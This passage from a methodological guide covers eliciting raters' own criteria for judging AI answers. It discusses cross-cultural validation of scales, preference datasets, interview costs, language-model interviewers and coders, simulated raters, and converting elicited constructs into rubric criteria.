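This doesn't yet show that the rater's own constructs are better than the supplied ones. The developer compares the two lists on the 22 pairs where only one of them was right, and the rater's own constructs were right in 14. If the lists were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time. With the same proportions, the rater would have to read roughly 160 pairs for the result to reach the 5% level, which is a lot for one person. The alternative is to test 20 raters on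 fewer pairs each and count those whose own constructs do better. If 15 of the 20 did better with their own, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance, since a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the lists were equally good.

No list of criteria can predict every choice, because raters don't always agree with themselves. The developer can estimate the limit by repeating some pairs two weeks later. Suppose a rater makes the same choice 80% of the time. If she makes her usual choice with probability *q* each time, she will repeat herself with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². This equals 0.8 when *q* is about 0.89, so even a perfect set of criteria could predict only about 89% of her choices. A score of 72% is therefore about 17 percentage points below the limit.

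In the second session, the interviewer can also repeat the interview with some of the raters. Half of them can compare the original answers again and the other half can compare new ones, which helps to separate changes in the rater from changes due to the answers. The interviewer elicits constructs without showing raters their old list, then asks each rater to score the original answers on their old constructs.

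The developer should write down in advance which results will count as failure and what to do about them.

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| A rater's constructs return no more often than they match another rater's | Don't build a personal rubric from them; consider a shared list |
| Her repeated ratings are little better than random | Clarify the constructs and repeat the ratings before using them |
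| Her own constructs predict her choices no better than guessing | Check that the scorer understood them; if so, don't use them as her criteria |
| Always picking the longer answer predicts just as well | Repeat the test with answers of equal length |
| Supplied criteria predict as well as her own, across many raters | Keep the supplied list, since eliciting has not improved prediction |
| Another rater's constructs predict as well as her own, across many raters | Use one shared list |

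Success doesn't prove that a construct caused the rater's choices. Answers that treat the tenant as an equal may also be the ones that contain a letter ready to send. The developer would need pairs of answers that differ only in tone, as when testing a ladder.

A construct's failure to predict a rater's choices can also be misleading, because no construct can predict choices between answers that hardly differ on it. If all 120 new answers are at the "admits doubt" end of "admits doubt / hides doubt", the construct will appear useless, even if the rater would reject any answer that hid doubt. Before dropping a construct, the developer should check how widely the new answers vary on it and, if necessary, add some at the missing end.

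## Working across languages and cultures

Suppose a developer has criteria that predict which of an assistant's answers tenants in Manchester prefer, and wants to offer the assistant in Berlin and Osaka. The developer can either translate the English scales or interview raters in each city to elicit their own constructs. With translated scales, everyone answers the same questions, but only about qualities that the first group named. New interviews can reveal other qualities, but someone then has to decide which German and Japanese constructs match the English ones.

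Translation can miss criteria such as form of address. An answer in German has to address the tenant as either the informal "du" or the formal "Sie". English has only "you", so no rater in Manchester could have named this contrast, and a scale translated from English would not include it. If the developer also has the answers translated, the translator will probably use one form throughout, so German raters may not mention the contrast either.

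### When a scale works the same way in two groups

Comparing scores between countries requires measurement invariance, which means that two people who see an answer the same way will give it the same rating, whichever country they are from.

Researchers usually test this in stages. They first check that the same questions belong together in both groups, for example that "warm / cold" goes with "personal / generic" in German as well as in English. They then check that a given increase in the underlying quality raises the rating on each question by the same amount in both groups. Finally, they check that people who see the same amount of the quality give the same average rating in both groups.

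The last check matters most for comparing averages. If German and Japanese raters find an answer equally warm, but the translator has chosen a stronger word for "warm" in Japanese, Japanese raters might give the answer a 4 where German raters give it a 5. The developer would then wrongly conclude that Japanese raters find it colder. If the scale passes only the earlier checks, the developer can still compare how closely warmth is related to liking in the two countries.

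To run the test, a researcher fits one statistical model to both groups at once. The researcher then makes the strength of each link equal across the groups, and next does the same for the starting point of each question. If the model fits much worse after either step, the scale doesn't work the same way in both groups. One or two questions may be responsible, and the researcher can drop them or let their values differ between the groups.

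### One questionnaire in three languages

Seaborn, Gessinger and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Cultural Validation of Partner Models for Voice User Interfaces*, translated the 18 word pairs of the voice-assistant questionnaire into German and Japanese. For each language, two people translated the pairs separately, then agreed on a joint version. A third person translated it back into English to expose changes in meaning, and the English questionnaire's author oversaw the process. Eight German speakers tried out the German version without difficulty.

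Trust and reliance were hard to separate in the Japanese version of the questionnaire. The English version has one pair for each, "reliable / uncertain" and "dependable / unreliable", but Japanese speakers often use the words for these ideas interchangeably. Seven people tried the first Japanese version and helped list synonyms. The researchers then paired *shinrai dekiru* (can be trusted) with *utagawashii* (doubtful), and *tayori ni naru* (can be relied on) with *shinrai dekinai* (cannot be trusted). Six people confirmed that they could tell the new pairs apart. The pairs still overlap, because one pole of the second negates a pole of the first, but the English pairs overlap in the same way, with "reliable" in one and "unreliable" in the other.

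In the main study, 185 German speakers and 198 Japanese speakers rated the voice assistant they used most. The researchers fitted the three English factors to each group separately. The table compares the results with those for the English version.

| Measure | Cutoff | English | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFI | above 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| TLI | above 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
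| SRMR | below 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.085 | 0.09 |
| RMSEA | below 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Alpha for human-likeness | – | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Alpha for flexibility | – | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The Japanese version has the best overall fit but the worst flexibility factor. The factor's alpha of 0.25 implies an average correlation of only about 0.10 between its three pairs, compared with roughly 0.2 in English and German. As in the English version, having only three pairs doesn't fully explain the low alpha. "Interpretive / literal" has a loading of 0.27 and "spontaneous / predetermined" 0.15, so flexibility accounts for only about 7% and 2% of the variation in their ratings. Overall fit can be good despite such weak loadings because a model easily reproduces correlations close to zero.

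Seaborn and colleagues suggest that flexibility may matter less to Japanese users' views of voice assistants. The translated words may also fail to express flexibility, or the difference may come from the samples. The Japanese participants were older than the German participants and more often men, and more of them preferred Google Assistant (58% compared with 30%). About a fifth of the Japanese participants had used an assistant frequently at first but now rarely did, compared with 3% of the Germans.

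The researchers describe the results as confirming the questionnaire's cross-cultural validity, but they fitted each group separately, which does not test invariance. At most, this addresses the first stage of invariance testing, whether the same questions belong together in each group, and flexibility performs poorly even at that stage. The average human-likeness score was 5.29 in the German group and 4.1 in the Japanese group. Without the later stages, nobody can tell whether the groups see their assistants differently or use the scales differently.

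A good fit also can't show what the original questionnaire lacks. In an earlier study that Seaborn and colleagues describe, Japanese participants imagined assistants that could show *omoiyari* (being mindful of others) and *kūki wo yomu* (reading the room). "Empathetic / apathetic" comes close to the first, but none of the 18 pairs covers whether an assistant can sense what a situation calls for. The researchers recommend writing new pairs for flexibility before testing again in Japan. Interviewing Japanese users would be a better way to find such pairs than translating more English ones.

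### Eliciting constructs in each country

In *Repertory Grid Technique as a Method for the Study of Cultural Differences*, Tomico, Karapanos and colleagues (2009) elicited constructs afresh in each country, from 17 Dutch and 16 Japanese industrial designers. They showed both groups the same six pens in triads, laddered up and down from the designers' constructs, and had the designers rate the pens. The Dutch designers produced 190 constructs and the Japanese designers 201. Two of the researchers independently sorted these into shared categories, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.82.

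Practical qualities came up most often in both groups. The Japanese designers talked more about comfort and how well the pens wrote, and in finer detail, mentioning the thickness of the line and the balance of the pen. The Dutch designers talked more about how easy a pen was to learn to use, whether it surprised them, and what it suggested about its owner. The researchers conclude that the Dutch designers were thinking about early use and the Japanese about prolonged use.

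The choice of pens is another possible explanation. All six were made for the Japanese market, and the researchers picked them because Japanese participants in a previous study had preferred them to 14 others. The Dutch designers may have talked about learning and surprise because the pens were less familiar to them. A developer who shows German raters only answers that tested well in Manchester would face the same problem. The Dutch designers also gave their interviews in English, while the Japanese designers used their first language, which may have affected how much detail each group gave.

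Tomico and colleagues laddered in both the Netherlands and Japan, but they pooled the results with the other constructs, so their categories don't show whether the same feature leads to the same reasons in both countries. A researcher could test this by keeping each ladder intact and drawing a separate map for each country. Tick-box tables would also allow the comparison, if they include reasons from interviews in every country.

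In *Probing Cultural Differences in Product Design and Consumer Evaluation*, ten British and ten Chinese participants compared 18 stationery racks, half designed by students in each country. The British participants gave 94 constructs and the Chinese participants gave 77. Both groups' constructs fell into the same categories, including appearance, shape, ease of use, creativity and function, in similar proportions. Yet each group thought its own country's racks were better, more attractive and easier to use. The British participants liked simple, rounded racks, while the Chinese liked complex ones with more functions.

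Here the groups seem to share dimensions but place the same designs differently on them. A translated scale for "easy to use" would make sense to both groups and still produce opposite rankings. The groups may find different designs easy to use, so opposite rankings would not necessarily mean the translation was faulty.

The study is too small to show that the two groups have the same priorities. Among the constructs most closely related to each person's overall judgement, seven of the British participants' 30 concerned shape, compared with one of the Chinese participants' 30. The overall pattern of differences was not statistically significant, but with 60 constructs spread over six categories, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

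### Fixed elements and free constructs

Researchers can make some comparisons without matching constructs. If everyone rates the same elements, a researcher can calculate how far apart each person places any two of them, whatever words the person used. Grid studies in Taiwan and Hong Kong have each done this within a single society.

| Study | What the researchers fixed | What each person supplied |
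|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese designers | six pens | all constructs, in any number |
| British and Chinese participants | 18 stationery racks and an overall "good design / bad design" scale | all other constructs, in any number |
| Taiwanese mothers | 12 elements, such as "my child" and "ideal self" | ten constructs |
| Hong Kong students | ten elements and two constructs | ten constructs |

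In *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan’s social transition*, Lin (2026) interviewed 63 mothers and compared those born before and after 1987, the year martial law ended. The younger mothers placed their child closer to their ideal self (an average distance of 0.83, against 0.98 for the older mothers). Their constructs were also more closely related (the first component accounted for 59% of the variation in their grids, against 53%). Both differences were only just significant. Twelve elements form 66 pairs, so a researcher who compares many of them will probably find a few differences by chance. Still, people in one country may differ by generation, and a comparison of national averages would hide this.

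*Evaluation of a Positive Youth Development Program* (Shek, 2012) used grids with 104 students in Hong Kong who had taken part in a three-year programme. Shek supplied two constructs, about self-understanding and resilience, because adolescents are "sometimes not very verbal". The students placed their present selves closer to their ideal selves (0.88) than they placed their remembered selves from before the programme (1.32). They rated both selves afterwards, so the result shows how they thought they had changed. Both studies show that Kelly's procedure can be used outside the West, though neither compared countries.

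AI answers suit this approach well because everyone rates the same text, apart from changes in translation. If raters in Berlin place answers A and B close together and raters in Osaka place them far apart, the interviewer can look for the Japanese constructs that separate the two answers, and only those constructs need careful translation.

### Starting from judges' comments

In comparative judgement, people repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a program turns their choices into a ranking. In *Identifying design values across countries through adaptive comparative judgment*, Ruesch, Bartholomew and colleagues (2019) had three panels from different countries judge the same student work. Each panel showed distinct design values and preferences.

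Researchers from this project, which covers the USA, the UK and Sweden, have tried to use grids to explain the judges' choices. They first organised the judges' comments in a grid, but the Swedish judges' comments were short, such as "B is better organized", and gave only one pole of a contrast. Isaksson Persson and Hartell (2021) therefore interviewed Swedish judges. *Is it Possible to Reveal Tacit Knowledge with ACJ and RGT?* reports one of these interviews, with a teacher who compared seven students' models of medicine dispensers in triads.

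The teacher's final ranking matched the Swedish panel's except that two neighbouring models changed places. The teacher had been one of the panel's judges, which weakens this evidence. The constructs help explain the choices. The winning dispenser gave a good overview, while the otherwise similar runner-up had a dark lid that hid its contents. The English report translates both *överblick* and *överskådlig* as "overview", so an English reader can't tell whether the teacher meant different things by them.

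One interview in Sweden can't explain why panels in three countries differed. That would require grids from judges in each country, with the same dispensers as elements. The researchers also suggest encouraging judges to write fuller comments. A developer could ask raters to finish two sentences for each preference pair, one about the answer they chose and one about how the other differed. This would give both poles with little extra effort.

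### Whether a group shares one set of answers

Before reporting what "Japanese raters" think, a developer should check that they largely agree with one another. Cultural consensus analysis, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986, tests whether people's answers to the same questions could come from one shared set of answers. It doesn't require the researcher to know the shared answers in advance.

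Suppose raters in Osaka judge 200 yes-or-no statements, such as "answer C is rude". Two of them agree on 86%. Guessing would give 50%, so to correct for guessing the researcher doubles 0.86 and subtracts 1, which gives 0.72. According to the theory, this is the product of the two raters' competences, where a rater's competence is the probability that they know the group's answer. If a third rater agrees with the first on 72.5% of statements and with the second on 70%, the corrected figures are 0.45 and 0.40. The first rater's competence is then the square root of 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40, or 0.9. The other two have competences of 0.8 and 0.5.

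With more raters, the researcher runs a factor analysis on all the corrected figures. The usual evidence for one shared set of answers is that the first factor is at least three times as large as the second and no rater's competence is negative. The researcher can then estimate the shared answers, giving more weight to raters with higher competence.

Pooling countries can make this test misleading. Suppose equal numbers of equally competent raters come from Berlin and Osaka. Each city has its own set of shared answers, and the two sets match on only 80% of the statements. The first factor will be four times as large as the second (0.80 / 0.20), so the pooled group passes the test even though the cities disagree on one statement in five. Analysing each city separately and then comparing the answers is safer.

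In matters of taste, "competence" only means closeness to the group's view. A rater with a low competence score may be careless or may belong to a minority whose criteria the developer needs to know. The analysis also depends on the choice of statements, because raters can agree on all 200 and still care more about something missing from the list.

### Preferences over AI answers in different countries

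*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants opened each conversation with a question of their own and scored replies from up to four models. The ranking of models varied by region. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, another ranked seven places higher in Africa, and a third ranked four places lower in the United States.

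These shifts don't measure cultural differences alone. Random samples of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings, and people in different regions asked about different things. For example, participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. Everyone took part in English, so the data can't show which contrasts they would have drawn in another language.

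PRISM contains both elicited and supplied criteria. Before the conversations, participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave, then rated the importance of attributes the researchers had chosen. Most agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which averaged 54. The importance ratings were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular replies, so a developer shouldn't build a country's rubric from them alone.

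Another problem is that the answers may be too similar to reveal what people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four answers each, three of which the researchers had selected to differ in values. The contrasts included secular versus traditional values and individual autonomy versus security. Preferences varied widely within every country, so a single set of criteria for each country would misrepresent many people.

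The 21 models in the study varied much less. In English, their answers leaned towards secular values and autonomy, and matched only 41% of the US participants' preference scores. When the researchers drew four answers independently from one model, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that emphasised security. When they instead asked the model for four answers "that represent diverse values", these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

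Choosing people from many countries doesn't solve this problem. The researchers took PRISM's prompts and replies and had a model judge pick the reply that better matched a given value. Training other models on these choices hardly moved them towards that value, even though the replies came from 21 models. When the researchers replaced the replies with deliberately varied ones, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons.

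The same problem would affect a grid. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users would want it to affirm their faith, while others would prefer secular comfort. If all six answers in a grid are secular, religious raters may give much the same constructs as everyone else, and the developer would wrongly conclude that their cultures are similar.

Zhang and colleagues used deliberately varied answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with the person's explanation. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which could support a consensus analysis if enough of the same people worked on the same prompts. The explanations may also suggest constructs, though people didn't always describe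 the answers they rejected.

### Combining the two approaches

A developer who can afford interviews in each country should do those first and translate afterwards. The answers that raters compare need to vary in ways that matter locally. Asking a model for diverse values helps, but the variety is limited to what the model comes up with, so people in each country should write or choose some of the answers. Models may also lean towards different values in different languages. Some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The developer can use the same six answers, translated, in every country to compare the distances between them, and add four local answers to bring out other contrasts.

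Interviewers should work in the rater's first language and keep their notes in it. Two bilingual coders, preferably one from each country, can then sort the constructs using the original wording as well as the translation. If they disagree about whether two constructs match, the developer can ask a few raters from each country to rate the same answers on both constructs.

Constructs that several countries share can become common scales, which the developer translates in both directions and tests for invariance with new raters. A construct that came up in only one country should also be tried in the others, because raters there may recognise it even though none of them mentioned it. If raters in Manchester can consistently tell which answers "read the room", that scale belongs in the common set; otherwise, the developer can keep it for Osaka and leave it out of comparisons between the two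 cities.

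## Costing a study and using language models to run it

Interviewing raters in Manchester, Berlin and Osaka costs nearly three times as much as interviewing them in Manchester alone. Most of the money pays staff to find raters, interview them, correct the transcripts, sort the constructs and test any scales based on them. Language models can take over part of this work, and one AI company has used a model to interview more than 80,000 people in a week. A developer who uses a model this way has to make sure that the criteria still come from the raters.

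### How many raters to interview

A grid interview usually takes one to two hours and yields about a dozen constructs. The studies of voice assistants, military AI and managers' performance all averaged close to 13 per person. Laddering interviews vary more in length. *Designing AI-Based Systems for Qualitative Data Collection and Analysis* (Rietz, 2021) reviewed laddering studies of information systems. Those published before 2014 averaged 32 participants and 53 minutes per interview, while later ones averaged 45 participants and 35 minutes. Total interviewing time hardly changed, going from 28.5 to 26.5 hours, perhaps because researchers' time was the main limit.

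Researchers often stop at saturation, the point at which further interviews add nothing new. The usual rule of thumb for grids is 15 to 25 interviews. The program *gridsampler* (Heckmann and Burk, 2017) replaces this rule with a simulation. The user enters how many constructs people tend to give and how likely each category is to come up, and the program draws many random samples. In an example from its guide, a sample of 20 people had a 75% chance of including every category at least once, and a sample of 40 was almost certain to. A sample of 50 had only about an 80% chance of including at least five constructs in 95% of the categories. A developer can run the simulation after the first ten interviews, using the category frequencies found so far, though these will leave out any category that hasn't come up yet.

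The main reason to add more raters is to find rare constructs. If one rater in ten would name "admits doubt / hides doubt", the chance that none of *n* raters names it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 12% for 20 raters, 7% for 25 and 1.5% for 40. For a construct that one rater in twenty would name, the chances are 36%, 28% and 13%.

The number of interviews needed also depends on the study's purpose. *Sample Sizes for 10 Types of Qualitative Data Analysis* (Wutich, Beresford and Bernard, 2024) reports that nine interviews can be enough to list most themes, but covering the different meanings within each theme takes about 24. Comparing sites or cultures takes 20 to 40 interviews per site, and web-based interviews may need larger samples. Wutich and colleagues also warn that saturation can come early just because the interviewer asks few follow-up questions, so raters may have more than five constructs even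 if ten shallow interviews all produce the same five.

### A sample budget

The prices and working times in this budget are invented. Raters earn €12 an hour and staff cost €40 an hour. The developer interviews 25 raters, then tests the resulting scales on two groups of 200 people.

| Part of the study | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers and piloting | 20 staff hours | €800 |
| Recruiting | €10 per interview, €1 per survey response | €650 |
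| Paying raters for interviews | 25 raters for 90 minutes | €450 |
| Interviewing | 2.5 staff hours per rater, with preparation and notes | €2,500 |
| Correcting automatic transcripts | 1.5 staff hours per rater | €1,500 |
| Coding constructs and ladders | two coders for 30 hours each | €2,400 |
| Testing scales | 400 people for 20 minutes, plus 40 staff hours | €3,200 |
| **Total** | | **€11,500** |

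Staff time accounts for just over three-quarters of the total cost and interview payments for only 4%, so underpaying raters saves almost nothing. Interview payments take a larger share with expert raters, since twenty-five physicians at €100 an hour would cost €3,750 instead of €450.

Each additional rater costs €284, including coding, so going from 25 to 40 raters adds €4,260. With the larger group, the chance of missing a construct that one rater in ten would name falls from 7% to 1.5%. A developer who only wants to know why raters disagree can skip the scale testing and its recruiting, which reduces the total to €7,900.

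If a rater paid €12 an hour needs three minutes to read two answers and choose one, each preference pair costs €0.60, and the same €11,500 would buy about 19,000 pairs. The one cent per comparison in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* would pay for only three seconds at that rate. Expert rubrics cost far more per prompt. If a physician paid €100 an hour needs 15 minutes to write about ten criteria, roughly HealthBench's number for each dialogue, each dialogue costs €25 and the budget covers 460 of them. Neither the pairs nor the rubrics would show which criteria users apply. The developer also pays for the interviews only once, because it can apply the resulting scales to new prompts.

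### Interviews run by models

Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang (2025), in *LLMREI*, had GPT-4o interview people about software they wanted. In 33 interviews, participants, mainly computer science students, played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. The interviewer had either a three-sentence prompt or detailed guidelines. Reviewers found about as many common interviewing mistakes in these interviews as in 18 earlier ones by trained students. The short-prompt version drew out more of the requirements for what the software had to do, 61% in full and another 13% in part, but the study had no comparable figure for human interviewers.

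The short prompt also led to more suggestions. About 15% of its questions introduced ideas that the participant had not mentioned, such as loyalty programmes, compared with 10% for the long prompt. Korn and colleagues found that these suggestions occasionally changed the direction of the conversation. This may help in a requirements interview, where a salon owner can decide whether she wants a loyalty programme, but it would defeat the purpose of a grid interview, which is to elicit the rater's own criteria.

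In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to typed interviews about seeking academic help. An AI based on a small open model interviewed 20 of them, and two trained but non-expert people interviewed the other 21. The median interview lasted about 29 minutes with the AI and 28 with a person. The AI asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers 14, largely because the AI took three seconds to produce a question and they took 39. The AI also collected 65% more text than they did.

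More text did not mean more specific answers. Coders rated specificity on a five-point scale, and answers averaged 3.6 with the model and 3.8 with human interviewers. The difference was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points. Five students skipped a total of 22 of the model's questions, and nobody skipped a question from a human interviewer. The model may have probed too often, or people may feel freer to ignore a machine. On the first day, the model repeated questions and once produced long irrelevant passages, so the researchers discarded four interviews and revised the system.

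The largest laddering comparison with people used Rietz's Ladderbot, an older kind of chatbot that followed fixed rules. It asked smartphone users, mostly German students, why they used particular functions. Other participants filled in an online laddering questionnaire, with or without a diagram of their earlier answers.

| | Questionnaire | Questionnaire with diagram | Ladderbot |
|---|---|---|---|
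| People | 91 | 80 | 85 |
| Average time | 7 min 52 s | 7 min 49 s | 16 min 37 s |
| Answers per person | 13.0 | 13.4 | 29.2 |
| Words per person | 82 | 79 | 230 |

Ladderbot produced almost the same number of links to values per person as the questionnaires did (8.7 against 8.3). Rietz concludes that it produced far fewer ladders ending in values, but this rests on total links (739 against 1,423), and twice as many people filled in questionnaires. Ladderbot may still have reached values less often, because longer ladders contain more indirect links, which raise the count. It also used some of its questions to ask about the drawbacks of smartphones.

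In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 216 laddering interviews about software screens, with scripted answers instead of real people. The script repeated itself if a question was generic and didn't use the user's words. The models ended 99% of the interviews at what they treated as a natural stopping point, but reached the script's final answer in only 81%. When they missed it, they had usually accepted an intermediate answer as the last one. In this system a "value" is a design requirement such as a clearer button, so the test provides little evidence about whether models can ladder up to personal values.

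The largest interview projects come from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals about AI at work for 10 to 15 minutes each. *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a later project in which Anthropic invited Claude users to similar interviews, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. At 10 to 15 minutes per interview, human interviewers would have needed 13,000 to 20,000 hours.

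Some of these interviews came close to laddering. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive. When Claude asked what that would make possible, some who had wanted to automate their emails said they wanted more time with their families. But the participants were active users of the product, and they talked about AI in general rather than comparing particular answers. There seem to be no published tests of a model running a full repertory grid on AI outputs.

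### Coding with a model

Coding is an obvious use for a language model because the work grows with every rater. Rietz's 256 participants gave 4,732 answers, which three coders and a facilitator sorted. Within minutes, a model can propose categories, assign each construct to one and flag likely synonyms.

There is little evidence on how well models do this. *MimiTalk* (2025) cites a study in which AI reached 71% consistency with human analysts when finding themes in interviews. This percentage doesn't correct for chance agreement or show where the AI and the analysts differed. If a model errs mostly on unusual constructs, it could agree with people on most of the material and still miss what the developer was looking for.

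Results also depend on whether an answer can go in more than one category. For the 80,508 interviews, Claude assigned each person's main hope for AI to a single category, such as "professional excellence" or "time freedom", but could assign their concerns to several. Someone who wanted both a better income and more time with their children therefore counted towards only one of those hopes. A construct that combines two distinctions would likewise lose one of them if it could go in only one category.

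### How the designer's criteria can return

A language model that interviews raters can replace their words with its own. Suppose a rater says that answer C "talks to me like my old headmistress". The model replies, "So a respectful tone matters to you?" She says yes, and the model records "respectful / disrespectful". The developer's rubric already includes respect, so the interview seems to confirm that criterion. But she may have meant that the answer was strict, or that it made her feel she had to ask permission. Human interviewers also substitute their own words, but they differ from one another, whereas one model can make the same substitution in every interview.

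Merging can have the same effect later. A model may group "talks to me like my old headmistress", "sounds like a leaflet" and "too chirpy" under "tone", although an answer could have one of these faults without the others. Models trained to be helpful and harmless may be especially likely to use such familiar labels, though none of these studies tested this.

The interview's design can make the problem worse. LadderTeam starts by offering the user four possible meanings of a vague remark, all written by the model. Anthropic's instructions for planning its 1,250 interviews included the researchers' hypotheses about each group. Such hypotheses help a model ask relevant questions, but they also reveal what the researchers expect to hear.

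A model may influence people even without suggesting an answer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had people discuss dilemmas with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The prompt named no values and told the model not to advocate any or recommend a decision. The conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards values that serve personal interests. Laddering also asks people to reason about their values, so raters should score the answers before a model asks them why their criteria matter.

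### Checks and their cost

The simplest safeguard is to limit what the model can generate. Guven and colleagues wrote the main questions themselves and used the model only for follow-up questions. In a grid interview, the triad question can be fixed text, and the model can choose from a few follow-ups such as "What in the answer shows that?" The model doesn't need the developer's rubric. If a rater asks for help, as one LLMREI participant did, the model can show her another triad instead of offering examples.

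The developer should store the rater's exact words next to any shortened label. Because the interview is typed, a program can search the transcript for each word in a construct and mark those that the model used before the rater did. A person can then decide whether the rater adopted the model's wording. The developer should also record the exact model version. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommended a model but did not record which one each participant used, so the interviews could differ partly because the models did.

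To check the model's coding, someone who hasn't seen its categories can sort a random sample of constructs by hand. Suppose she checks 60 of 300 constructs and finds that the model misplaced six. The error rate in the full set is then probably between 5% and 20%. If rare constructs matter, that range is too wide to justify leaving the rest unchecked. She should also read every construct that the model merged with another or left out, because a random sample will contain few of these.

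The most informative check is to assign raters at random to a model or a human interviewer and compare the constructs. Coders mark the constructs that the developer's rubric doesn't cover, without knowing which interviewer elicited them. If 36 of 120 constructs from human-led interviews fall outside the rubric, but 18 of 120 from model-led ones do, the model may be steering raters back to the rubric. Constructs from one rater tend to resemble one another, so the developer should compare the averages per rater. New constructs also have to matter, and the developer can test this by using them to predict choices the rater made before the interview.

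These checks use up much of the saving in a small study. In the sample budget, a model saves four staff hours per rater, or €160, because it conducts the interview and a typed chat needs no transcription. Suppose writing and piloting its instructions takes 30 hours (€1,200) and the comparison needs ten additional human-led interviews (€2,840). With 25 raters, the model saves €4,000 but costs €4,040 to set up and check, excluding usage charges. With 200 raters, it saves about €28,000 after these costs. Coding their constructs by hand would cost €19,200, so the developer would have a strong reason to automate that as well.

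### Simulated raters

A simulated rater is a language model that answers in a person's place, unlike a model interviewer, which still gets its answers from people. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) used simulated respondents for a survey on home heating in the UK. The researchers told a model to act as a resident of a home of a certain age and size, then asked it to choose between heating options.

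Simulations can match some survey answers fairly well. In 2024, Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people and had it answer questions from a long-running American social survey as each person would. The model matched their answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later. For a person who repeats 80% of her answers, the model would match about 68%.

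Choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task from reporting one's attitudes. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) studies something closer to choosing. A model interviewed 46 people for an hour each, and the researchers tested whether the interviews could predict 25 decisions that involved conflicting values. They conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to decide. So a transcript in which a tenant describes herself as independent may not be enough to predict whether she will put up with a lecture from a chatbot to get a useful letter.

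*Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) uses simulated product choices to supplement data from people, with a method that assumes the two will differ to some degree. This approach could help estimate how much weight raters give to known criteria. It is less suited to finding new criteria because a simulated rater can only name contrasts the model comes up with. The models in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote mostly generic criteria.

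Simulated raters are more useful for rehearsing an interview. A developer can have one give vague answers, contradict itself or ask for suggestions, and see whether the interviewing model stops too early or suggests a criterion of its own. The study's results should not include constructs from these rehearsals.

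## Turning constructs into a rubric and a reward

The interviews give a developer constructs in raters' own words, such as "lectures me / treats me as an equal". These constructs describe the few answers that raters compared, but training a model produces far more answers than anyone can read. To score those answers, the developer has to turn each construct into a criterion that a model judge can apply, and decide how much weight to give it.

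The developer picks a construct, ladders it down to features of the text, and describes each level of the scale. The developer then tests whether other people and a model judge apply the scale the same way, sets a weight for the criterion, and checks the finished rubric on new outputs.

### Writing the criterion

The best constructs to convert are those that correlate with how much the rater likes an answer. In the invented grid of six answers to the tenant, "treats me as an equal" had the highest correlation with liking (0.91). But two readers could easily disagree about what counts as a lecture, so the interviewer ladders down.

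When asked what in answer C lectures her, the rater points to the remark that she should have read the contract before signing. In F, she points to the paragraph on the photographs she failed to take. "It blames me for something I can't change now," she says. D is mostly about tenants' responsibilities, though it doesn't blame her for anything in particular. She gave B a 4 because it tells her what to do without saying why, and E a 4 because it gives no reason to choose any of its options. A explains why she should ask the landlord for each thing.

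Her remarks lead to four yes-or-no questions. The judge asks them in order and stops at the first yes.

| Question | Level if yes | Answers at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Is most of the answer about the tenant's mistakes or duties? | 1 | D |
| Does it blame her for something she can no longer change? | 2 | C, F |
| Does it remind her of a duty she did not ask about? | 3 | none |
| Does it suggest an action without giving a reason? | 4 | B, E |
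| None of these | 5 | A |

The levels match her ratings exactly, but only because the developer wrote the questions to fit those ratings. Level 3 is a guess, since none of the six answers belongs there. The developer can write an answer that does, such as answer A with a general reminder about cleaning, and ask her to rate it. If she gives it a 2, reminders bother her as much as blame, and the two questions should lead to the same level.

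Other researchers have published rules for writing criteria. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, require each criterion to check a single point that a judge can verify from observable facts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude into 329 criteria. A higher score must always mean more of the behaviour, so they score excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback separately. A developer can do the same with constructs such as "blunt / flattering", on which the middle is best, by making each pole its own criterion so that an answer loses points for going too far in either direction.

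The scale in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) is an example of described levels for such a quality. It runs from responses that challenge the user's view of a conflict, through neutral and mildly supportive ones, to those that glorify the user. About 1,000 people rated responses written for each level, and perceived flattery rose from level to level as intended. Trust and perceived competence were highest around the middle. A single weight can't represent that pattern, because it always rewards more support or always rewards less.

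### Testing whether others apply it the same way

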